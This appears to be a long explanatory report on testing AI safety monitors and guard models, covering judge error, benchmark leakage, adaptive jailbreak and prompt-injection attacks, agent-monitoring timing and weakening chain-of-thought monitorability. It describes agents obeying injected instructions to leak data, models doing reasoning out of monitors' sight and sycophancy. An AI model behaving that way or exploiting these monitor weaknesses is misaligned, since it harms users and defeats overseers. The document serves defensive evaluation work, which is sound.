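Llama Guard 3 8B caught 90% of the jailbreak combinations in Bassani and Sanchez's study but only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in Young's, although both studies drew on the same public collection of jailbreaks. Labelling may again explain part of the gap. Bassani and Sanchez put a clearly unsafe request inside each jailbreak. Young used the collected jailbreaks as they were and expected a refusal every time, even though a text that only tells a model to ignore its rules may contain nothing on Llama Guard's list of harms. Young's labels are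 thus close to the vendor's position in the dispute over Lakera Guard and the opposite of those in BELLS-O.

### Guard model or generalist?

Later results don't support the conclusion a buyer might have drawn from BELLS, that the most capable general-purpose model would make the best monitor. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related general-purpose models on jailbreaks. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also detected fewer attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, had a false-positive rate of 12.5% and a detection rate of 86.4%, compared with 15.9% and 90.5% for GPT-5.2. Waibl and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the models that ignored the planted notes in Zanolini's payment experiments, so current general-purpose models may do better.

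A general-purpose model's score also depends on how the deployer words the question. Switching from the short question to a longer one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the moderation requests from 74.5% to 84.5%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. In the European Commission's tests, Mistral 7B missed 13% of the unsafe prompts with a simple instruction and 2% with one borrowed from a guard model. Published scores for a general-purpose model are therefore only a rough guide to how it will perform as a monitor with a deployer's own prompt.

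General-purpose models can also fail to give a verdict. The small gpt-oss-20b returned nothing usable for 27% of the jailbreak prompts, and Waibl and colleagues excluded those prompts from its rates. With Claude models, the provider's safety filter sometimes blocked the reply, which they counted as a flag. Without those cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on jailbreaks would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. A deployer has to decide what its software should do when the monitor gives no verdict, and that decision changes both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

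Hosted services of either kind can change without notice. Waibl and colleagues compared their moderation results with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's detection of harmful replies had risen by 7.8 points and its false-positive rate on requests from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because of an update. GPT-5.2's detection of harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 points, although they had asked for the same version, and they could not identify the cause. A downloaded guard model stays the same until the deployer replaces it, so an old test result is easier to rely on.

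The evidence is best for guard models that anyone can download. Young and the European Commission's researchers tested only these, and Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Waibl and colleagues included a few commercial services but could not get access to two others. A buyer of a hosted product like Harbour Screen may have to arrange its own test.

Acme doesn't have to choose only one type. Waibl and colleagues published counts of how often pairs of monitors disagreed, which help show what a second monitor would catch that the first misses. Qwen3Guard missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful requests. Of those 56, the guard models Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B and PolyGuard-Qwen caught 9 and 12, while the generalists gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B caught 23 and 25. These four models had nearly the same detection rate on their own, between 92.9% and 93.5%.

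The correlation between Qwen3Guard's misses and those of the other two guard models (r in the earlier formula) was between 0.6 and 0.7. With the two generalists, it was between 0.4 and 0.5. Qwen3Guard and Ministral 3B still missed 31 requests in common, compared with about 4 expected if their failures were independent. The requests were plain, and the people making them weren't trying to deceive either monitor.

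## How can a test of a monitor mislead?

Two careful tests can give the same guard model very different scores. BELLS-O and Young's study did so for Qwen3Guard, partly because the two teams labelled their prompts differently. A monitor's score can also depend on the choice of judge, the source of the prompts and how persistent the tester is.

### The judge is part of the score

Some tests only compare a monitor's flags with labels that people gave the prompts beforehand. Others send attacks through a whole application, model and monitor together, and someone must then decide whether each attack succeeded. With thousands of replies, testers usually leave that decision to text-matching rules or to a judge, a language model that labels the results of a test. The attack success rate is then

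(1/N) × Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is one of N attack attempts and yᵢ is the system's reply. J is 1 if the rules or the judge count the attempt as a success, and 0 if they don't. A different J can give a different rate for exactly the same replies.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Garak, a free program that sends many kinds of attack to a language model and reports how many succeed. They ran 25 attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's own checks, mostly text-matching rules, and a judge built on Grok 4.1 each labelled every reply. In 22 of the 25 categories, their labels differed on more than 5% of replies. In six categories they differed on more than half, and in one on 97%.

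Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge could move a category's reported rate by up to 33 percentage points either way. This is a worst case because it comes from the share of replies on which the Grok judge disagreed with a third labeller, and some of those disagreements would cancel out in the overall rate.

The third labeller, which they call a verifier, was GPT-5.2 instructed to make several checks before each verdict. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own checks agreed with the verifier on 72% of replies and the Grok judge agreed on 89%. Erez and colleagues describe this as a rise in accuracy, which came from replacing Garak's checks with the Grok judge. The verifier supplied the reference answers, and because it is also a language model, a mistake it shares with the Grok judge would count as a correct answer.

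To check the verifier, the first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with it on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the verifier had counted a failed attack as a success. This result is reassuring, but only one person did the labelling, and the sample averaged only eight replies per category. In four of the 22 categories, Garak's own checks agreed with the verifier more often than the Grok judge did, so a tester may do best with a mixture of the two.

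The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking of models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight labellers, some of them judges, score the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. According to OpenAI's moderation service, attacks succeeded more often against Llama 3 (7.7%) than Llama 2 (3.5%). According to the classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark, they succeeded less often against Llama 3 (1.9%) than Llama 2 (4.4%), although that difference could be due to chance. When one of the researchers labelled the replies, the two models came out about equal.

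The HarmBench classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI's service was given only the replies, not the requests. Of the 34 Llama 3 replies that it flagged and the researcher did not, 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The measured attack success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as a success but 1.3% if only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

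### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. Let a be the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. On average, the measured rate is

ta + f(1 − a).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of replies correctly for both. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For this to happen, the judge must count 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

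A tester who knows t and f can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing the result by t − f. For the first system, (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) gives 0.5. To estimate t and f, people have to label a random sample of replies from each system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

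The correction matters most when few attacks succeed. If the true success rate is 2% and the judge labels 90% of successes and 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be 6.7%, and most of the reported successes will be mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with people's labels on 6,642 replies and found that, on average, the judges did little better than chance. An earlier judge had marked all of those replies as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges guess at random in ordinary tests. A tester should still have people check the replies that a judge marks as harmful. Adding more judges is a poor substitute, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

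### Who stopped the attack?

When an attack on a whole application fails, the monitor may not have stopped it, because the model refuses many requests by itself. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the monitor's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Their monitors replaced each blocked reply with a fixed sentence, so the researchers could identify every block exactly and attribute any other refusal to the model. In one test with disguised requests, the guard model WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the model behind it refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for fewer than half of the refusals.

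WildGuard blocked 98 out of 100 disguised requests when it was given the plain request behind each one. A deployed monitor would never receive that text, but Zhang and colleagues found that several public testing programs can supply it by accident because of how they are built. They also sent requests in a format that a text-only guard model cannot read. The application still refused 91 out of 100, and the application's own model produced all of those refusals.

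A tester can fix this with little extra work by reporting blocks and refusals separately and running the same attacks again with the monitor switched off. The second step matters because the model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. For Acme Retail, the most useful figure is the share of attacks that succeed without Harbour Screen and fail with it.

### Prompts that favour one system

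A monitor may do well on a public test because the test was in its training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that some base models, the general models from which developers build specialised ones, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from public benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, some scores fell substantially and the models' ranking changed. These were general benchmarks, but many guard models start from base models, and a vendor may also train directly on public jailbreak collections.

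A test can overstate a monitor's performance when its prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts, even if the monitor wasn't trained on those particular prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested this with simple attack classifiers and 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. It measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher when the training and test prompts came from the same collections than when the test prompts came from a collection left out of training. Each collection has a recognisable style, and a program could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise collections instead of attacks. A fairer test uses collections that the vendor has never trained on, or prompts written after the vendor released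 the version under test.

New prompts can still favour one system if a related model wrote them. In an early run of BELLS-O, the small Mistral model Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful requests and won by a wide margin. A modified Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 requests, so Waibl and colleagues suspected a fingerprint, meaning regularities in one model's writing that a related model can detect. After they had another model paraphrase those 380 requests, Ministral's detection rate fell to about 94%, and no other monitor's score changed much. The three-point fall amounts to about 33 requests, or nearly 9% of the 380.

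In the final version, the Mistral models show no special advantage on the machine-written requests. But Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select those requests and was also one of the monitors tested. It detected 77.4% of them and only 57.8% of the others, the largest gap for any monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-largest gap. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that Haiku chose requests that are easy for Claude models to detect. Testers can reduce this problem by taking prompts from several sources, reporting results for each source, and excluding from the ranking any model that wrote or selected prompts.

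### Benchmarks published by vendors

A vendor that publishes a benchmark usually chooses the categories, the prompts and its rivals' settings. It can also keep improving its own product until it scores well. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* names a best monitor in each of six categories, such as jailbreaks, personal data and mentions of competitors. Waibl and colleagues noted that most of the winners are the company's own products. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025), the company describes itself as "a top performer across multiple benchmarks".

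The products may really be the best at these tasks, especially at unusual ones such as spotting competitors' names. The index also measures speed, and the company published a report on its methods. A buyer can't learn from the ranking how the same products would do on prompts that Guardrails AI didn't choose.

A vendor can also raise its monitor's detection rate by setting a more sensitive threshold, so comparing detection rates is fair only at similar false-positive rates. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own monitor, handles this better than most. It sets the monitor's threshold to match the false-positive rate that Lakera published for the same dataset, then compares detection rates. Where Lakera published no such rate, the paper assumes 1% and marks the result. It also shows how much the vendor's own score would vary on a sample as small as the rival's. However, the vendor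 compared its new results with rivals' older published scores, whereas a neutral tester would test every product itself.

According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the software for Mozilla.ai's registry of guard models treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same revision of a dataset and the other test conditions match.

### Opponents who adapt

Most of the tests described so far use a fixed list of prompts. A monitor can do well on such a list because it detects those particular attacks, but an attacker who is blocked will try something else. In adaptive testing, the tester does the same, changing the attempts in response to what the monitor blocks.

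In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two defences let through more than 95% of the adapted attacks, after letting through as little as 1% of a fixed set. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the results. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human testers, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

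Those rates don't predict how often visitors to Acme's shop would get past a monitor. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all. A monitor may be good enough for a shop if beating it costs more than the stolen data is worth, so test results have to include how much effort the tester spent.

Specialised detectors can also do well against fixed attacks but worse against adaptive ones. PIGuard did well on the fixed prompt injections in BELLS-O and was among the strongest defences in the fixed test of *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Attacks had low success rates against those defences on the 420 fixed cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The adaptive test used only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, so the two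 sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 fixed attempts had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2%, while one adaptive method succeeded about 5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 9% against Fable 5.1. These are models, not monitors, but the fixed attempts also made them look far safer than they were.

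An adaptive test can mislead if the tester lacks skill, time or knowledge of the product. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that the tester should know the policy that the defence enforces. Alotaibi and Ahmed required this knowledge for all their results, and they identify the one defence for which they lacked the resources for an adaptive attack, so a buyer can give that result less weight.

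### What 300 clean results can show

Suppose a tester sends Harbour Screen 300 attacks, drawn at random from some large population of attacks, and it catches them all. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. (The limit of 1.3% that Waibl and colleagues give for no false alarms in 300 comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

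A monitor with a 1% miss rate gives much less protection against someone who can try repeatedly. Over k independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

For the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts to stay below 5%, the monitor's miss rate would have to be about 0.05% or lower. A tester would need around 5,800 independent trials without a miss to support the claim that the rate is that low.

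Many test sets contain far fewer independent trials than prompts. One jailbreak collection in BELLS-O has more than 8,000 harmful prompts, but its makers built them all from ten requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this reuse makes the variance of a measured detection rate about 53 times as large as it would be with independent prompts. The collection therefore estimates the rate only about as precisely as 155 independent prompts would.

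When a buyer compares results, the number of attempts also has to match. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the first method could have looked far better without being any better per try.

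Neither calculation describes a skilled attacker who adapts. The 1% limit applies to attacks drawn from the same population as the test, but a skilled attacker looks for attacks in that population that the monitor misses, or for attacks outside it. The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. An attacker who learns from each block can improve the odds, and can reuse an attack once it works.

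For example, a monitor might always miss one of 100 kinds of attack and always catch the other 99. On a random sample, its miss rate would be 1%. An attacker who tried each kind once would succeed within 100 attempts, and could then succeed every time by repeating the kind that worked. Someone who kept resending the same blocked message might never get through. Acme could cut the search short by suspending accounts after several blocked messages, but neither formula includes that.

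### What a test report should disclose

The table shows what Acme might find in a good report on Harbour Screen, with invented entries.

| Item | Example | What Acme can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hosted version 4.2, tested 2–6 November 2026 | Whether the result applies to the version on sale |
| Threshold | Default setting; an unclear verdict counts as "not flagged" | Whether Acme would use the monitor in the same way |
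| Prompt source | 600 harmful prompts by two named testers, 400 by a named model; 3,000 harmless customer messages; none published before the test | Whether the monitor could have trained on the prompts or had a related model write them |
| Labelling rule | Written definition of harm; the judge's version, instructions and cutoff; two people checked 300 random replies | Whether Acme would call the same things harmful, and how often the judge is wrong |
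| Tester effort | Three people who knew the monitor's policy, 80 hours, up to 200 attempts per goal | How determined an opponent the test represents |
| Results on fixed prompts, with 95% intervals | Flagged 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts (93.5% to 96.2%) and 12 of 3,000 harmless ones (0.2% to 0.7%) | Whether a rival's better score could be due to chance |
| Adaptive result, with 95% interval | Testers got past the monitor on 9 of 40 goals (about 12% to 38%) | How much protection remains when the attacker adapts |

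Testers should report the test dates as well as the version number for a hosted monitor, because it can change without notice. Wan and colleagues recommend most of the details in the labelling row, and they suggest using more than one judge to score close comparisons. Testers should also report who paid for the test, who chose the prompts and whether the vendor could stop publication.

Publishing every prompt would make the test easy to check but would soon spoil it, since vendors could train on the prompts and attackers could copy the ones that worked. Waibl and colleagues release their datasets only on request. A commercial tester could keep most prompts private and publish a few mild examples from each category with their labels, so that Acme could check whether it agrees with the labels.

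## What can monitors of AI agents detect, and how is that tested?

Most of the tests described so far gave a monitor a single message or reply to judge. An agent such as Acme Retail's assistant may take dozens of steps to finish a task, including reading emails, searching databases and sending messages. The record of its work mixes text from the customer, the agent and every outside source the agent has read. Any harm may also be visible only when someone reads several steps together.

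*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, contains harmful tasks split into steps that each look harmless. When guard models read only the first step, none of them flagged more than 5% of the tasks. When they read all the steps together, the best one, Llama Guard 3 8B, flagged 27%. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest is 13 times the size of the smallest. The guard models read only the written requests, so these figures don't measure what the models would have caught by watching an agent carry out the tasks.

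### What the monitor reads and what it judges

A monitor that reads only the latest message processes little text, but it can't connect that message with earlier ones. Rereading the whole record after every message makes this possible, but the amount of text to process grows quickly. For a record of 72 equally long messages, the monitor would process 2,628 messages' worth of text instead of 72. It can avoid rereading everything by keeping a memory, such as a running score or a few quotations, but it may then drop a detail that matters later. A buyer of a product that screens one exchange at a time, as Check Point's does, should ask whether earlier exchanges still influence the verdict.

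The vendor also has to choose what the monitor checks: whether the conversation looks malicious, or whether the agent's latest action is harmful. If an email tells Acme's assistant to export customer records and the assistant ignores it, the conversation contains an attack but the agent has done nothing harmful.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), of the University of Oxford, compared these designs in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark has about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. In 2,828 others, a tool returns text containing an injected instruction. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of these and ignores it in 947. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's messages and invented most of the tools' replies.

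The researchers tested 17 monitors, of which 14 were prompts for generalist models and three were set-ups of guard models. The table shows six of them, with Gemma 4 as the generalist. AUC is again the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful record above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detection rates are for a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

| Monitor | Split-up requests: AUC | Split-up requests: detection rate | Injection: AUC | Injection: detection rate |
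|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, reads and judges the latest action only | 0.91 | 80.7% | 0.92 | 81.5% |
| Gemma 4, reads everything, judges the conversation | 0.96 | 97.5% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Gemma 4, reads everything, judges the latest action | 0.95 | 95.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 0.91 | 83.4% | 0.80 | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 4, the benchmark's policy list | 0.93 | 89.5% | 0.80 | 52.0% |
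| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.90 | 69.3% | 0.63 | 24.2% |

The monitor that judged the conversation did best on split-up requests and was close to guessing on injection. Every injection record contains the injected instruction, including the harmless ones, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction can't distinguish harmful records from harmless ones. This monitor gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless injection records. When the same model read the same conversations but was asked about the agent's latest action, the problem disappeared almost completely. The pattern held for the other generalist models, although small ones judged actions less well. On injection, the AUC of the action-judging monitor fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter one.

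If a monitor raised an alarm for every record containing an attack, even one the agent ignored, Acme would interrupt harmless work whenever a web page contained an instruction that its assistant had already disregarded. A vendor might still argue that such records deserve an alarm, as in the dispute over Lakera Guard's false alarms. But that argument doesn't justify the alarms from monitors that judged only incoming text. In the cases where these monitors could stay within the 10% limit, most of their alarms on harmful records came before the injected instruction had arrived.

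Minor settings can also ruin a good design. One Qwen model, left in its default reasoning mode, used up its output limit before it gave a score. The software recorded each missing score as the lowest score, and the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.50.

### When the monitor has no category for the failure

Pramod and colleagues point out that the guard models they used have no category for an agent that obeys an injected instruction. For example, an agent might forward a private email because of an instruction on a web page, yet the text it writes may contain nothing on a guard model's list of harms.

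Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's own policy list helped only with split-up requests and left the AUC on injection unchanged. Qwen3Guard has no setting for a custom policy. Both guard models expect user and assistant turns to alternate, so the researchers also checked whether the input format was to blame. Presenting the tools' replies differently moved the AUC by less than 0.02. The weakness probably comes from the models' training, which a deployer can't change by editing the policy list.

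Developers have begun to train guard models on agents' records, with uneven results. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that one such model, AgentDoG, judged complete records better than the model it was built on but judged single steps worse. Acme would need a guard that judges single steps well, because a verdict on the complete record would arrive after the email had been sent. The paper's own model, also called StepGuard, was trained for both tasks and scored 84.8% accuracy on steps and 83.0% on complete records, but those figures come from its developers.

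### An alarm at the right moment

A detection rate counts an alarm anywhere in the record. To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues marked a harm window in each harmful record, which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the final goal. In one 72-message record, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be too late, and one at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong.

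On split-up requests, including a harder set mixed with harmless ones, the conversation-judging monitor detected 96% of harmful records, but its first alarm fell inside the window in only 17%. That share was 43% for the action-judging monitor and 50% for one that extracted suspicious quotations before judging them. Nearly all the other alarms came too early. These timing scores are generous because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. With a threshold fixed beforehand on separate harmless records, the quotation-extracting monitor dropped from 50% to 38% and the action-judging monitor from 43% to 21%. The monitor that read only the latest action then scored 33%, higher than the one that read everything.

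Early alarms can be justified. Of the 21 examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which the labelling rules placed outside the window. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis. Many deployers would want an alarm while the agent was still drafting.

*DreamGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing monitor, measures the share of harmful records in which the monitor intervenes before the first hazardous step. A monitor that stopped every agent at its first message would score almost perfectly, so the score means little without a false-positive rate.

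Monitors also flagged many records in which the agent refused to cause harm. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of the harmful records so that the agent refuses at the moment the harm would have begun. The conversation-judging monitor flagged about 95% of these copies and gave the refusals an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. With most models, monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies because of messages before the refusal. Acme's staff would spend time reviewing conversations in which the assistant had behaved correctly.

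They would also have many other false alarms to review. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor detects 99.7% of harmful conversations but also flags 10% of the rest, only about 1% of its alarms are correct. When the limit on false alarms was lowered to 2%, five of the six combinations of core Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold. The near-perfect AUC on injection therefore doesn't mean that the monitor is ready for a shop's traffic.

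### What one execution can't show

Some failures may leave no sign that a monitor could detect. For example, a fault in a shared service could make Acme's assistant give a customer someone else's delivery address, and the answer would look the same as a correct one. Someone would have to run the request again with the other customer's data changed and compare the two answers to find out whether that data affected the original answer.

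Xu (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, measured this limit in *The Oversight Gap*. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the records a system produces when it works properly, and P₁ the distribution when it leaks. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of records:

TV = max over A of [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

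It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the clean records that a monitor passes and the leaking records that it blocks. If A is the set of records that the monitor passes, then

balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½·TV.

No monitor that sees only one execution can beat this bound, however capable it is. If TV is 0.4, the limit is 70%. For example, 40% of leaks might show the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type in place of an address, while the rest look exactly like correct answers. The best monitor would block 40% of leaks and pass 100% of correct answers, and the average of those two rates is 70%.

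Xu then tested how close language models come to the limit. In 40 constructed tasks, an assistant tells a user one personal detail. The correct value and the leaked one came at random from the same list of four, which made TV exactly 0. Replacing a chosen share of the leaked values with values of another kind raised TV to that share. At TV = 0, nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. At TV = 1, where every leak had the wrong kind of value, they averaged 60.9%, and the best model scored 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the right list scored 100%.

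The program had the lists and the models didn't, but recognizing that a blood type isn't an address doesn't require a list. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no difference at TV = 0, as the bound requires. Much of the shortfall therefore arose because the monitors had not been told what to look for, which one sentence can fix if someone has anticipated the failure.

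### A second run

For leaks that look like correct answers, Xu tried adding a second run with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the answer if the stated value differed between the two runs. Monitors that only predicted the second run's value scored 50.4%. Their predictions matched the real value 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had just read. Monitors that received the result of an actual second run scored 90.0% with the rule and 65.8% without it.

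Six models that received the rule and the customer's correct value from storage scored 100%. The bound depends on the monitor's input, so adding the stored value raises the bound. If Acme holds the customer's address, it can make the comparison with a short program, without a language model or a second run.

A second run is harder to use when the system words its answers differently each time, because a rule that blocked every difference would block nearly everything. Xu therefore had monitors compare only the requested detail. These monitors scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, but they caught only 1.4% of leaks in other details mentioned in passing. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

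Xu also proved that this trade-off follows from the harmless variation itself. Suppose an answer contains ten details, a leak is equally likely to affect any of them, and each varies harmlessly 10% of the time. Comparing s details gives a balanced accuracy of

½[1 + (s/10) × 0.9ˢ].

The best result is about 67%, with nine or ten details. With ten details, the comparison would flag 65% of clean answers. A deployer can improve this result by reducing the harmless variation, for instance by comparing stored values instead of wording.

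### Do the constructed tasks generalise?

The bound holds for any system, but nobody knows the TV of a real one, and the measured percentages depend on the tasks and models. Xu repeated the experiment with a real flaw in a production model server's software, although the leaked values were still constructed. The scores were similar to the earlier ones, at 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule.

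Other changes mattered more. When Xu lengthened agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns, five of seven models did as well as before or better, but the other two lost up to 39 points. Their scores on short sessions did not predict this. Xu also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view a user expresses, by running each question again with the opposite view. Two runs and the rule gave an average of 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50%. A vendor that has tested its monitor on leaks therefore can't assume the method works for other properties.

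The named models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do much better than 60.9% where the evidence is visible, but they can't do better than chance where TV is 0. Constructed tasks can also contain accidental clues. Two judges approved all 40 tasks in an earlier version of Xu's test, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

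Running a request twice also requires control that a monitor vendor may not have. Harbourgate could screen Acme's traffic, but only the operator of a shared service could change another shop's data inside it. An agent that sends emails or makes payments would also need a safe copy of its environment for the second run, or it would repeat those actions.

Pramod and colleagues' records are artificial in a different way. In many of the injection records, the instructions to Gemma 4 required the agent to announce exactly what it was about to do. A real agent might make the tool call without comment, which could be harder to judge. Removing the agent's commentary from 50 records of split-up requests did not reduce detection by the monitor that judges conversations, but this check did not include injection records or the monitors that judge actions. The researchers also caution that good results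 do not show how a monitor would perform against an opponent trying to evade it.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that reasoning too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. A vendor could honestly advertise a high detection rate that depends on the monitor reading the model's reasoning.

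The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent.

An outside vendor may not receive the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models leave the reasoning out by default. Acme can't pass on reasoning it doesn't receive, and a summary may omit the sentence that would have raised an alarm.

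A monitor that relies on an agent's visible reasoning can also get worse even if the monitor itself doesn't change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, and the model's developer can break some of them with a new release. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. If Acme moved its assistant to a model like that, Harbour Screen's detection rate could fall while its version number, threshold and certificate stayed the same.

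The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that made the reasoning of three test models more informative after other training had degraded it. But the model's developer would have to do this extra training, and neither Harbourgate nor Acme can ensure that it does.

Harbourgate can measure how much its monitor depends on an agent's reasoning by testing it on the same records with the full reasoning, with a summary and with no reasoning, for each model its customers use. If the monitor still works well without the reasoning, Acme can treat the reasoning as helpful but not essential. Otherwise, Acme should retest the monitor before switching its assistant to a new model.

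## How could an assurance case for a monitor be built?

If a tester uses a language model to decide whether Harbour Screen caught each attack, someone has to check that model. Using another model to do so doesn't solve the problem, because that model needs checking too. Nor does using a large panel of models. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a method for finding software flaws with AI agents, reports that more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a security flaw that did not exist. Models from a different family helped somewhat, finding mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved. The method still ends with a practical test because agreement among agents had been so unreliable.

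A buyer therefore needs some checks whose answers don't depend on a language model's judgement.

### Where can the checking stop?

The checking can stop at a set of test messages that people have labelled and the vendor has never seen. People can disagree about the labels, and the set only covers what its makers thought of. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a tool that works systematically through the sequences of tool calls an agent could make. The tool found over 20% residual unsafe cases, which existing benchmarks had not exposed. The set is also hard to keep hidden. To test a hosted monitor, Acme Retail has to send every message to Harbourgate, which could save them. Acme can forbid this in the contract and replace part of the set each time it tests.

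A deterministic check, such as a program that compares an email's destination with the address on the order, avoids the labelling problem. But someone has to write the rule in advance, and nobody can write a short program that recognises harmful medical advice.

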